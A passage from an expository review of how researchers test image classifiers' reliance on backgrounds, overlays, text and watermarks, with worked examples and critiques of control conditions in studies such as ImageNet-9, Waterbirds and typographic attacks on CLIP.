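Zhu and colleagues also gave both tasks to volunteers, with the classes merged into 127. The volunteers were more accurate than the network on objects (81.25% to 75.32%) but less accurate on backgrounds (18.36% to 41.65%). The comparison was uneven, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem that people and networks recognise things differently. The network was trained on hundreds of thousands of photographs with black boxes, while the volunteers were only familiar with the classes. The test sets also differed. The volunteers saw 256 photographs covering all 127 classes, or about two per class. The network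 was tested on all 50,000, where classes merged from many old ones had more photographs, so it could score higher by predicting the common classes.

The black box also gives clues to the object's class, because it reveals the object's size, position and proportions. A wide, low box is more likely to hide a crocodile than a bottle. *Time for a Background Check!* (2020) tested 32 networks on 31,801 validation photographs with the object under a white patch rather than a black one. The more powerful networks could classify some of these images that the weaker ones could not.

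### How ImageNet-9 takes a photograph apart

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, objected to the black rectangles for the same reason and built test images that allow better control. ImageNet-9 merges part of ImageNet into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images, and each image has exactly one bounding box. A larger training set, IN-9L, has about four times as many images.

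A box also contains the background in its corners, so for most variants Xiao and colleagues needed the object's outline. They got it with GrabCut, an algorithm that Rother, Kolmogorov and Blake published in 2004. Given a rectangle around the object, it works like this:

1. Treat every pixel outside the rectangle as background, and every pixel inside as a possible part of the object.
2. Fit a colour model to each of the two groups. A model gives the probability of any colour in its group.
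3. Relabel the pixels inside the rectangle as "object" or "background" so that the total cost is as low as possible. Each pixel costs −ln p, where p is the probability of its colour under the model for its label. Each pair of neighbouring pixels with different labels adds a penalty, which is smaller where the colours differ sharply.
4. Refit the colour models to the new labels and repeat until little changes.

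The penalty for separating neighbouring pixels keeps the outline smooth and pulls it towards visible edges. It also explains why GrabCut often leaves thin strips of background attached to the object. Suppose green pixels enclosed by a dog's fur each add 2.5 less to the total GrabCut minimizes when labelled background than when labelled dog, and each separated pair of neighbours adds 1.5 (both numbers are invented). Labelling a gap of 20 by 20 pixels as background lowers the total by 1,000 but separates 80 pairs, which adds 120, so GrabCut cuts the gap out. For a strip 20 pixels long and one pixel wide, the same change lowers the total by only 50 and separates 42 pairs, which adds 63. GrabCut therefore keeps the strip as part of the dog, and a sliver of lawn appears against the new background.

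GrabCut has no idea what a dog is, and it does badly when the object and its surroundings have similar colours. Xiao and colleagues removed the worst outlines from the test set by hand, but not from the training sets. The variants are:

| Variant | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Kept | Kept |
| Only-BG-B | Whole box painted black | Kept |
| Only-BG-T | Whole box filled with copies of the background | Kept |
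| No-FG | Outline filled with black | Kept |
| Only-FG | Kept | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Kept | From another image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Kept | From an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Kept | From an image of the next class on the list |

### The background gap

The obvious measure of a classifier's dependence on backgrounds is the fall in accuracy from Original to Mixed-Rand. But a Mixed-Rand image differs from its original in more than the type of background. GrabCut has trimmed the object, and there is a seam around it. Mixed-Same images have gone through the same steps, with a background that still suits the class. Xiao and colleagues therefore compare the two mixed sets:

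background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Mixed-Same is the sham edit here. If a classifier fails whenever an object has a rough outline, it fails equally often on both sets and the gap is zero. These are the results for two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on IN-9L and one on all of ImageNet:

| Test set | Trained on IN-9L | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 96.2% |
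| Mixed-Same | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Mixed-Rand | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background gap | 14.3 points | 6.0 points |
| Only-BG-T | 43.6% | 17.8% |

The network trained on IN-9L loses 20.7 points from Original to Mixed-Rand, and the ImageNet network loses almost the same amount, 19.9. The sham edit, Mixed-Same, shows that the reasons differ. The IN-9L network loses 6.4 points on Mixed-Same and a further 14.3 when the background has a random class. The ImageNet network loses 13.9 points on Mixed-Same, about 70% of its total loss. Without Mixed-Same, a reader would conclude that both networks depend equally on backgrounds.

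Across all the networks in the study, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on IN-9L. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training on finer classes cut the gap by only 2.3 points, and using more of the same training set hardly changed it.

Mixed-Same is an imperfect control because it replaces the background with one from another image of the same class. "Fish" includes sharks in open water and tench in an angler's hands, so the new background can be quite wrong for the object. Some of the accuracy lost on Mixed-Same may therefore reflect real dependence on the background, which the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand accuracy leaves out. That gap is also slightly diluted if Mixed-Rand can draw backgrounds from the object's own class, because one in nine of its images would then be equivalent to a Mixed-Same image. Excluding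 those images would raise the gap from 14.3 points to about 16. Mixed-Next avoids this problem by always using a background from a wrong class, and the IN-9L network's accuracy on it is 18.7 points lower than on Mixed-Same.

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, they found at least one background that made the classifier answer with the background's class. The most effective insect background made it label 52% of non-insect objects "insect". This shows that a background can override a plainly visible object. But the 87.5% figure is a worst case over many attempts per object, so it is weak evidence of how often backgrounds mislead a classifier in practice. With one random background per object, the same kind of network still classifies about three quarters of objects correctly. The search also lacks a sham control using backgrounds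 from each object's own class, and some objects might fail on the worst of several hundred of those too.

The same objection applies to another of their main figures, that a standard classifier needs the background for about 35% of images. They counted images that the network classified correctly in the original but not in Mixed-Rand, which includes any image that failed because of a bad outline or a seam. The network, trained on the smaller Original set, scored 86.0% on Original, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand. More than a third of the drop from Original to Mixed-Rand had already occurred in Mixed-Same, where the background still comes from the correct class, so 35% is probably too high.

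A network can learn to ignore backgrounds. When Xiao and colleagues trained one on Mixed-Rand, where the background doesn't help identify the object, its accuracy was 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand, so the gap between the two disappeared. But its accuracy on Original was 73.2%, almost 13 points below that of the network trained on ordinary images.

### Which artifacts the gap cancels

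The black box in the background-only sets can itself indicate the object's class, and Xiao and colleagues measured how much. They tested a network trained on Only-FG, which has no backgrounds, on Only-BG-B, which has no objects. Guessing among the nine classes would give 11.1% accuracy, but the network scored 23.6%, presumably by using the size of the box.

An exact silhouette reveals far more about the object than a black box does. A network trained and tested on No-FG, where the black area has the shape of the object, reached 70.9% accuracy, compared with 54.3% for one trained and tested on Only-BG-B, where the black area is a box. Training on IN-9L instead of Original raised accuracy on No-FG from 42.2% to 55.8%, but on Only-BG-B only from 32.9% to 34.0%. The extra training data seems to have taught the network to use silhouettes, which would explain most of its improvement on No-FG. This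 does not directly affect the background gap, since neither of the mixed sets contains a black area.

Xiao and colleagues filled the box in Only-BG-T by tiling it with the largest strip of background beside it. They chose this over a generative model because such a model might have learned to fill a hole in a flower with an insect. Tiling adds no new object, but its repeating pattern and visible joins can still outline the box. The network trained only on objects scored 22.6% on these images, hardly less than on those with black boxes.

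The tiling affects the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, because both sets take their backgrounds from Only-BG-T. A background from a dog photograph has a tiled patch where the dog was. Another dog of similar size hides most of the patch, but an insect may leave more of it visible. The size of the patch also hints at the class of the original photograph, which matches the new object's class in Mixed-Same but usually not in Mixed-Rand. Both effects would widen the gap, though probably not by much, because box size alone reveals little about the class.

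The effects of cutting errors come closer to cancelling in the gap between the two mixed sets, because both sets contain the same objects with the same outlines, including the missing ears and the slivers of lawn. A missing ear has the same effect on every background, so that effect cancels. The effect of a sliver cancels only in part, because it also depends on contrast with the background. A green fringe around a dog almost disappears on another lawn but stands out on snow.

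Comparing accuracy on same-class and other-class backgrounds cancels some pasting artifacts, but mismatches in light and scale cancel least. Pasted objects cast no shadow in their new setting in either set, but light and scale differ between the sets because photographs of the same class tend to be alike. Fish usually appear in blue underwater light, and insects in close-ups with a blurred background. A fish pasted onto another fish's background will therefore often have roughly suitable light and scale, whereas on an insect's background the direction and colour of the light and the apparent distance are wrong. If accuracy is lower on other-class backgrounds, treating the whole gap as an effect of background class wrongly includes the effect of these mismatches. Rendering the object and background together in 3D can make the light consistent, and a diffusion model can redraw the background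 around the object, but both methods introduce artifacts of their own.

Mismatched light, contrast at the edges and visible tiles make the gap too large, while Mixed-Rand images with a suitable background make it too small. These errors could explain a one-point difference between two classifiers' gaps, but they alone are unlikely to explain the difference between a gap of 14 points and one of 6.

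### Newer classifiers

The figures from 2020 describe networks that are now old. *LeVLJEPA* is a method for training an image network on captioned pictures without using mismatched pairs, and *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares it on ImageNet-9 with two baselines, InfoNCE and SigLIP, which carry the names of established training objectives that do use such pairs. In each case the network stays frozen, and only a linear classifier on top of it learns the nine classes. The closest match from 2020 is the ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L:

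| Network | Original to Mixed-Same | Original to Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on IN-9L (2020) | 6.4 points | 20.7 points | 14.3 points |
| InfoNCE (2026) | 6.6 points | 18.7 points | 12.1 points |
| SigLIP (2026) | 7.0 points | 18.1 points | 11.1 points |
| LeVLJEPA (2026) | 6.0 points | 17.2 points | 11.3 points |

The newer gaps are only slightly smaller, and all of them are larger than the 6.0 points of the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in 2020. These networks were trained too differently to tell how much of the improvement comes from the newer designs. LeVLJEPA has the smallest drop on both mixed sets, which *LeVLJEPA* presents as the smallest loss under background changes. SigLIP is ahead by 0.2 points once the Mixed-Same drop is subtracted, but neither lead is large enough to matter.

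The effect is also uneven, which an average over nine classes hides. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) tested 40 classifiers with ImageNet accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%. Li cut eight kinds of object out of MS-COCO photographs and pasted them at a fixed size onto eight kinds of background, then first used half of the classifiers to compare each combination with the same objects on flat grey. Airplanes lost 51 points on buildings but only 4 on clouds, while dogs lost no more than about 2 points on any background. Horses lost 9 points even on grass, where one would expect to find them. Grass is unlikely to suggest that a horse is something else, so a background may also do harm just by being busier than grey.

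Li then looked for the hardest pairing, the one-to-one assignment of backgrounds to objects on which these 20 classifiers did worst, and tested the other 20 on it with new photographs. He first checked each classifier with a sham edit, pasting each object back onto its own background. If this changed the number of correct answers out of 800 by more than eight, he excluded the classifier. Six of the 20 failed this check on the new photographs. The other 14 averaged 50.3% correct on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest pairing.

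This sham is stricter than Mixed-Same because the surroundings are the same. But it compares totals, in which new errors and new correct answers can cancel out. It also controls only for the pasting, not for mismatched light. The 6.6-point difference comes mostly from airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Without those two objects and two backgrounds, the remaining drop was too uncertain to meet Li's criterion.

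Two equal responses to a change of background can have different causes. *DECAF* (You, 2026) examines this by taking two images with the same object and different backgrounds, gradually revealing both from the same uninformative image, and recording the difference between the classifier's two scores at each stage. If the difference is 1.5 when the images are half revealed, it counts as evidence when the scores for the complete images differ in the same direction, and as contradiction when they differ in the opposite direction. If the complete images get practically equal scores, the 1.5 counts as fragility, a reaction that occurs only while the images are partly revealed.

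In his study, You applied this to 72 models on ImageNet-9, 24 of them ordinary ImageNet classifiers. He picked cases with almost the same size of response but different behaviour in a separate test. The largest of his three components matched the behaviour in 96.4% of cases, while the size of the response alone matched it in 35.0%, about what guessing among three options would give. When he changed only how the images were revealed, the total response grew by almost 80%, with evidence barely changing and fragility more than quadrupling. The procedure can therefore produce a large part of a measured response. You notes, however, that fragility doesn't identify the cause, which could be either unfamiliar images or a classifier that was close to undecided.

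### Waterbirds and swaps inside the network

All of these tests use pasted images on a classifier that may not have been trained on any. Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids that problem because every image in it is a composite, so the classifier is trained on images with cut edges. Each image has a bird, cut out using a mask supplied with the original photograph, on a background of land or water, and the classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, while the test images are more balanced. Because the experimenters set the correlation between bird and background, the results show how a classifier responds to a strong misleading clue, but not how strong such clues are in ordinary photographs.

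Researchers usually report the accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. *Inference Dynamics*, a preprint (Wang and Lu, 2026), reports an average accuracy of 96.8% after ordinary training, but 75.8% for the worst group (both are means over ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16). It also reports 47.7% for the worst group on UrbanCars, a dataset where the background and an extra object beside the car are separate clues to the class. Each clue points to the right class in 95% of training images, independently of the other, so both do in about 90%.

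Their main question is what happens to a background clue inside the network. They take a bird on water and make a second image with the same bird, in the same place, on land. Both images go through the classifier, and at every layer Wang and Lu store its internal states, the lists of numbers it has computed for each location. They then rerun the first image and, at one chosen layer, replace the states at the background locations with those from the second image. The rest of the network finishes the calculation. They repeat this separately for each layer l and compute a withdrawability score:

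W_l = (z_c(x) − z_c(swap at l)) / (z_c(x) − z_c(x′))

As before, z_c is the logit of the class predicted for the original image x, and x′ is the edited image, which here has the other background. Suppose the logit for "waterbird" is 8 on water and 5 on land. If a swap at an early layer lowers it to 5.3, the score is 2.7 / 3 = 0.9, so changing the background states at that layer lowers the logit almost as much as changing the image. If a swap at a late layer lowers it only to 7.6, the score is 0.4 / 3 ≈ 0.13, because the water has already affected other states in the network.

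Wang and Lu call it lock-in when the score stays at or below 0.20 for three layers in a row. They found lock-in in 86.2% to 93.1% of pairs, depending on the dataset and network, and it typically began 57% to 66% of the way through the layers. They also measured the share of the difference between the two runs that remained at the background locations. In 79.6% to 88.5% of the pairs with both transitions, that share fell before the withdrawability score did. In these pairs, the clue spreads to other locations while a swap at the old ones can still undo it.

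The network architectures partly explain these results. ViT-B/16 normally computes its prediction from one special token, which has no image location and collects information from all the others. Wang and Lu never swap that token, so replacing the background tokens after the last layer can't change the prediction. The score therefore has to reach zero at the end, and only the depth at which it falls is informative. In ResNet-50, each location draws on a larger area of the image as depth increases, so the states at the bird's location soon include some information from the water. Enlarging the swapped area delayed lock-in but did not remove it.

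The preprint's subtitle, which says that classifiers keep using visual cues after their removal, also overstates the result, because the main Waterbirds comparison replaces the cue instead of removing it. The second image has land in place of water, and land is evidence for the opposite class, so the denominator measures the change from a helpful background to a misleading one. This may also explain why Wang and Lu's baseline of editing the images directly lowered accuracy on birds in their usual setting from 98.1% to 93.0%.

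Wang and Lu are more careful about artifacts than most. Both images in a Waterbirds pair use the same cut-out with the same edge, and an automatic check rejects a pair if pixels outside the edited region have changed by more than a rounding error. A second check uses another network to compare the two foregrounds. To catch halos, seams and leftover pieces, they looked at 100 random pairs for each dataset and editing method. If more than five were visibly flawed, they revised the method and inspected a new sample. This excludes bad methods but can leave flawed pairs in the dataset, and a method that spoils 9% of its pairs would still pass about one inspection in ten.

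They also ran a sham edit that replaced water with different water, and report that it did not produce the same pattern across the layers. In another check, they chose the new background without regard to the bird's class. Across 2,312 pairs, the depth of lock-in correlated at 0.79 with the depth from the first method, and the median difference was 0.11 of the network's depth. The choice of replacement background therefore affects the result for a single image, but images that lock in early with one background tend to do so with another.

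Wang and Lu used the finding to design a correction. A small added network chooses a layer before lock-in and replaces the background states with estimates of what they would have been without the clue. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 75.8% to 93.8%, compared with 91.4% when the correction always acted at the same layer. The correction needs a background mask for every image, and the network was trained on the same kind of edited pairs used to define lock-in.

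## Pasting objects, patterns and text onto images

Swapping a background changes everything around an object, whereas an overlay leaves most of the photograph unchanged and puts something new on top, such as a second object, a clump of leaves or a word. An overlay hides part of the picture, as a grey square does, and also adds new evidence, usually deliberately. Blank fills can add evidence too, but by accident. The effect of the evidence an overlay adds is hard to separate from the effects of hiding part of the picture and of the traces left by pasting.

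### An elephant in the living room

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) ran the best-known test of this kind, using object detectors rather than classifiers. A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, so its output can show effects on objects other than the pasted one. They cut an elephant out of one MS-COCO photograph along its outline, pasted it into a picture of a living room and moved it around. The detector, a version of Faster R-CNN that was among the strongest available, missed the elephant at many positions and labelled it "chair" at one. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch. Some of the affected objects did not overlap the elephant.

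Random pairs of photographs gave similar results. But Rosenfeld and colleagues tried about a thousand positions for a typical pair and ranked them by how many new labels appeared, so the published pictures show unusually bad cases. Their count over 29 images is more informative. At each position they matched the boxes from before and after the paste and computed

S = (sum of the overlaps of matched boxes) / max(n′ − 1, n)

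Here n is the number of boxes in the original and n′ the number afterwards, less one for the pasted object. An overlap of 1 means that two boxes coincide. Suppose the original has four boxes. After the paste, three remain with overlaps of 0.96, one has gone, and the elephant has a box of its own. Then S = 2.88 / 4 = 0.72. A position counts as affected if S is below a chosen threshold:

| Threshold | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
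|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 10.3% | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| Paste covers at most 20% of any object | 3.1% | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| Paste covers no object | 2.4% | 4.5% | 4.95% | 9% | 22.4% |

Most of the effect is local, and changes at a distance are real but fairly uncommon. At a threshold of 0.5, one position in five is affected overall, but fewer than one in twenty when the pasted object covers no other object. At the highest thresholds, most of the changes counted are boxes that have shifted slightly, while lower thresholds miss some real changes, such as the lost object in the example. S also falls if the detector gives the elephant two boxes, even when nothing else has changed.

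Rosenfeld and colleagues offer several explanations, including the pasting itself. Copying an object along its outline leaves abrupt edges unlike those in ordinary photographs, and an elephant among books is also an unlikely scene. Another possible explanation is a step that classifiers lack, in which a detector proposes many overlapping boxes and keeps only the highest-scoring one in each cluster. If the paste lowers that box's score, a discarded box can reappear and affect detections further away.

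They think the main cause is probably feature interference, where the features a detector uses for one object also carry signals from the pixels around it. In their demonstration, another detector labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". The label stayed the same when they blacked out everything outside the cat's box, but changed to "cat" when they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat. When they then added random noise outside the box, the label changed to "dog". The demonstration used only one photograph, and black fill and noise can change predictions by themselves, so it illustrates the explanation but is weak evidence for it.

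They also copied objects to new places within the same photograph. Detections still changed even though the copy came from the same camera and scene, so an odd combination of objects can't be the whole cause. However, the copies still had hard edges, and the study has no sham edit to measure their effect. The usual sham, pasting an object back exactly where it came from, would not help because it reproduces the original image pixel for pixel. Pasting in a piece of wallpaper cut in the shape of an elephant would be a better control.

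*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used a generative model to paint objects into street scenes and tested detectors such as Grounding DINO, which searches for whatever a text prompt describes. When robots were painted at random places on the road, the misses clustered in certain parts of the image, and location mattered more than the kind of object. This is some indirect evidence that position can matter even without a cut-out edge, at least for whether a detector finds the new object.

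### Leaves and rubble compared with grey

Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, came closer to separating the effect of what an overlay hides from the effect of what it adds. They covered irregular areas of car photographs with flat grey, smoke, vegetation or rubble. They had trained the classifier, a vision transformer, on unobstructed photographs of 196 types of car. Vegetation and rubble lowered its accuracy more than smoke or grey did. If two fills hide the same area, any difference in accuracy between them must come from what they add.

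To summarise such results in one number, researchers plot accuracy against the share of the image that is hidden and take the area under the curve. For a worked example with invented figures, take a classifier tested at five levels:

| Share hidden | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 80% | 72% | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Foliage | 80% | 52% | 28% | 12% | 4% |

The area is the mean of the interval averages, each calculated from the accuracies at the interval's two ends. For grey, the interval averages are 76, 66, 48 and 20, so the area is 52.5. For foliage it is 33.5, so the leaves lower the area by 19 points beyond the loss from grey. This slightly understates the effect of the leaves, because grey also adds something to the image, though the resulting bias tends to be mild in transformers. The area also doesn't show the shape of the curve. A classifier with accuracies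 of 80, 80, 65, 23 and 4 also scores 52.5, but it loses no accuracy with a quarter of the image hidden and fails more abruptly later.

*OASIC* counters the distraction by painting the overlay grey. A program finds the pixels that look unlike a normal car photograph, greys them out, estimates how much is hidden, and chooses a classifier trained with about that much grey. This raised the area by 23.7 points over a classifier trained on clean photographs, and by 18.5 over one trained on photographs partly covered by vegetation. Both gains come from removing the texture and from training on grey patches, so neither measures the effect of distraction alone.

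The program also becomes less reliable as more of the car is covered. One measure of its quality is how often it rates a random covered pixel as more suspicious than a random uncovered one. Guessing would score 50%. For rubble, the score fell from 94.4% with 20% of the image covered to 58.4% with 80% covered. Gijzen and colleagues write that their program consistently beats a rival that needs to be told what to look for, but the rival scored higher, 73.9% to 66.8%, when vegetation covered 80% of the image.

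### Solid and scattered patterns

The layout of the hidden area matters too. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) covered photographs of 18 kinds of military vehicle with five grey patterns, from 0% to 100% in steps of five. "Slide" is a solid area that spreads from the left, "bars" are six vertical strips, and "grid" blanks random cells of a grid. "Rain" consists of thin streaks and "snow" of dots one to three pixels wide. They divided the area under each curve by the accuracy on unobstructed images, so that 100% would mean no loss at all. (Their printed formula divides by one interval too few.) Three of the nine pretrained models scored as follows:

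| Model | Clean accuracy | Snow | Rain | Grid | Bars | Slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50x4 | 34.8% | 38.2% | 32.6% | 48.9% | 50.0% | 72.2% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 34.8% | 60.0% | 54.7% | 64.5% | 54.5% | 74.8% |
| PE-Core, ViT-L/14 | 81.0% | 60.4% | 62.2% | 76.7% | 81.1% | 78.8% |

PE-Core, a newer model of the same general type as CLIP, lost 21.6 points of accuracy under bars and 60.2 under rain when 80% of the image was hidden. Van Woerden and colleagues conclude that scattered patterns do more harm than solid ones in all their experiments. This is a little too broad, since ViT-B/16 scored lower on bars than on snow. They also describe the grid as scattered but average it with the solid patterns. Moving it to the scattered group cuts PE-Core's gap between the two groups from 17.6 points to 13.5.

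In Song and colleagues' tests on bird photographs, retrained networks performed far better with scattered gaps than with one rectangle. The vehicle models, which had no such retraining, generally performed worse with scattered patterns. Much of the harm from snow therefore probably comes from the dots themselves rather than from what they hide. Snow affected ResNet-50x4 the most, which fits the earlier finding that black patches disturb convolutional networks more than transformers.

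Dividing by clean accuracy can lower a model's score when the model improves on clean images. When van Woerden and colleagues trained a new final layer on another CLIP-type model, its clean accuracy rose from 55.6% to 84.0%, but its snow score fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. They present this as a loss of robustness. Multiplying each score by its clean accuracy gives the ordinary area, which is 30.0 before training and 30.2 after. The trained model was much better on clean images but worse on some damaged ones (43.1% against 49.1% with 30% snow), and the two were about equal over the whole range. Low clean accuracy can also inflate a score, because guessing among 18 classes already gives 5.6%, which is 16% of the clean accuracy of ViT-B/16. The collection is small, with roughly 540 test photographs, and each evaluation ran only once.

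### Words on objects

Text added to an image can strongly affect a classifier's prediction while covering little of the picture. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a short text for each label and choosing the closest match. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that writing in the image could override the object. CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod, and a dog pictured with the word "pizza" as a pizza, as The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* recounts. Goh and colleagues called these typographic attacks. They also confirmed the effect with simple classifiers trained on CLIP's internal features, so it doesn't depend on comparing the image with written labels.

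These examples are less clearly errors than they seem, because a photograph of an apple with an "iPod" note contains both an apple and the word, and the list of labels has no option that covers both. When people added a label that described both, CLIP made the mistake much less often.

A word could also do harm simply as a pattern of high-contrast strokes. Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, provide a useful comparison, because they covered ImageNet photographs with icons as well as with text. These are accuracies on 16 broad classes:

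| Model | Clean | Text overlay | Icon overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception ResNet V2 | 97.0% | 51.8% | 22.2% |
| ViT-B8 | 99.1% | 96.2% | 88.2% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 88.0% | 65.7% | 76.2% |

Text lowers CLIP's accuracy almost twice as much as icons do, while icons lower the other two models' accuracy more than text does. If strokes and borders alone caused the errors, CLIP should show the same order as the others. The size of the drops is less informative, because Stimberg and colleagues tuned their overlays to reduce one convolutional network's accuracy as much as possible while keeping the object recognisable to people. Mirror-written text would be an even closer control than icons, because it puts the same amount of ink in the same place. Flipping a picture hardly changes CLIP's internal representation of an object, but it does change its representation of writing.

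Digital text is a fair substitute for real handwriting. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) compared photographs of objects with handwritten labels, versions with the writing removed, and versions with digital text. An earlier version of the paper, *SCAM* (2025), reports that the digital attacks closely resemble the handwritten ones. The mechanism is also fairly specific to the attention heads (the parts of a transformer that pass information between patches) that carry written text. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* describes a 2025 defence that suppresses these heads without retraining. It improved accuracy by up to 19.6% on a 100-class version of ImageNet with misleading words.

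### The watermark on cardboard boxes

Classifiers trained without captions can learn to rely on writing too. Many ImageNet training photographs in the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, put a transparent watermark with the Chinese word for "shortcut", repeated three times, on every ImageNet validation photograph. None of the carton photographs in that set had a watermark before. The last two columns show the rise in accuracy on cartons and the rise in the average probability of "carton" over all photographs, in percentage points:

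| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop with watermark | Carton accuracy | Carton probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 26.7 | +40 | +7.56 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.6% | 6.2 | +34 | +0.82 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 76.5% | 4.4 | +12 | +0.01 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | 77.9% | 3.6 | +16 | +0.03 |

Li and colleagues treat both the overall drop in accuracy and the carton gain as measures of reliance on the watermark. The gain is much better evidence, because a watermark that merely damaged the pictures would lower accuracy on cartons too, so damage can't explain a rise of 40 points. The overall drop includes errors caused by strokes across the middle of an object. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.7 points while its average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.56, which suggests that most of the new errors went to other labels.

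The carton evidence for CLIP is weak because ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so a gain of 12 points is only six photographs. Li and colleagues did find similar watermarks on carton pictures in LAION, a web collection used to train some versions of CLIP, so the explanation is plausible for those versions.

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) credits earlier work with finding the same behavior in VGG16. *Mark My Words* (2023) compared Chinese, Latin, Hindi and numeric watermarks, and found that the outputs of ImageNet classifiers separated marked from unmarked images much better when the marks were Chinese. Latin watermarks also put strokes on top of a photograph, so adding them is close to a sham edit, and the comparison indicates that the script matters and not just the presence of an overlay.

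Researchers can run a stricter test by adding a watermark before training. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) marked chest X-rays with a different symbol for each of five diagnoses. During training, the symbols usually matched the diagnosis. Each diagnosis then had two test sets, one with its symbol on X-rays of patients who had the condition and one with the symbol on X-rays of patients who didn't. The symbol looks the same in both sets, so a classifier that does well on the first and badly on the second is using the symbol as evidence of the diagnosis, rather than only being disrupted by an extra mark on the image.

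*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* describes remedies that reduce a classifier's reliance on one misleading clue but increase its reliance on another. When watermarks were added to the test images, a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures gained 52 percentage points of accuracy on cartons, compared with 40 for a standard ResNet-50, although its overall accuracy fell less (17.3 points against 26.7). *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the fact that any set of edits changes only some of the misleading clues in real data. Backgrounds may also matter more than watermarks. In *MiMu* (2025), transformers trained on altered versions of ImageNet-9 relied more strongly on backgrounds.

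### Patches designed to cause errors

Researchers chose most of these overlays without using feedback from the network under test. DPatch, a method from 2018, instead adjusts the pixels of a small patch until an object detector fails. Success shows that a harmful patch exists, which matters if someone may be trying to fool the system, but not how often an ordinary sticker or leaf would cause the same failure.

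Some studies fall between the two. Rosenfeld and colleagues did not optimise any pixels, but they ranked a thousand positions by the damage done, which is a mild search for bad cases. *SwordBench* (2026) tests newer models, including DINOv2 and SigLIP, on photographs with the name of another class written on them, but keeps only the pairs of photograph class and word that cause a large drop. It also trains its classifiers on images with their own class names written on them, to make them more sensitive to text. The drops it reports therefore don't measure how often writing misleads such models in ordinary use.

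### Borders, scale, shadows and impossible places

The cut edge is the best-studied artifact of pasting, mainly because it spoils training data. Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017), in *Cut, Paste and Learn*, wanted detectors that could find particular products in a kitchen. They pasted cut-outs of the products onto photographs of indoor scenes, trained Faster R-CNN on the results, and tested it on real kitchen photographs. With plain pasting, the training tended to pick up the edges of the cut-outs and neglect the products. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects with few false alarms:

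| Border in the training images | Score |
|---|---|
| No blending | 65.9 |
| Gaussian blur along the edge | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending | 58.4 |
| A mixture of all three | 72.4 |
| All three on copies of the same scene | 73.7 |

Poisson blending smooths the edge of a pasted object by forcing its border to match the new surroundings, while keeping the differences between neighbouring pixels inside the object. This can shift the colours of the whole object. Dwibedi and colleagues write that the blending methods improve performance, but Poisson blending alone lowered the score by 7.5 points, and from 57.7 to 20.7 for one brand of rice. According to *DeePaste* (2021), Poisson blending often hides large parts of the pasted object.

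In training, Dwibedi and colleagues got the best results by varying the pasted object's edge while keeping everything else the same, so that the edge no longer helped to locate the object. A similar approach would suit a test. If a classifier's answer changes when only the blending changes, the border is affecting it, and the spread of answers gives a rough measure of how much. Dwibedi and colleagues did not try this on a finished classifier.

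Blending does not correct an object's scale. Rosenfeld and colleagues copied their objects pixel for pixel, so an elephant photographed from far away could appear no taller than a chair in the living room. Blending also does not correct missing shadows or mismatched light. Dwibedi and colleagues ignored both problems and still got good detectors, and they argue that detectors depend more on the look of a small region than on the consistency of the whole scene. This is somewhat reassuring for tests of detectors, but it is weak evidence about a classifier that combines information from the entire image. Digital watermarks largely avoid these problems because a real watermark is also a flat layer added to a finished photograph.

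An impossible location is an artifact only in some studies. An elephant floating above a bookcase is a reasonable, if extreme, test of whether context affects recognition. But if the study is about whether a network can recognise partly hidden furniture, the floating is an unwanted second change. A 3D scene avoids it by letting the experimenter stand the elephant on the floor, at the right size and with a shadow.

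## Using style transfer to set shape against texture

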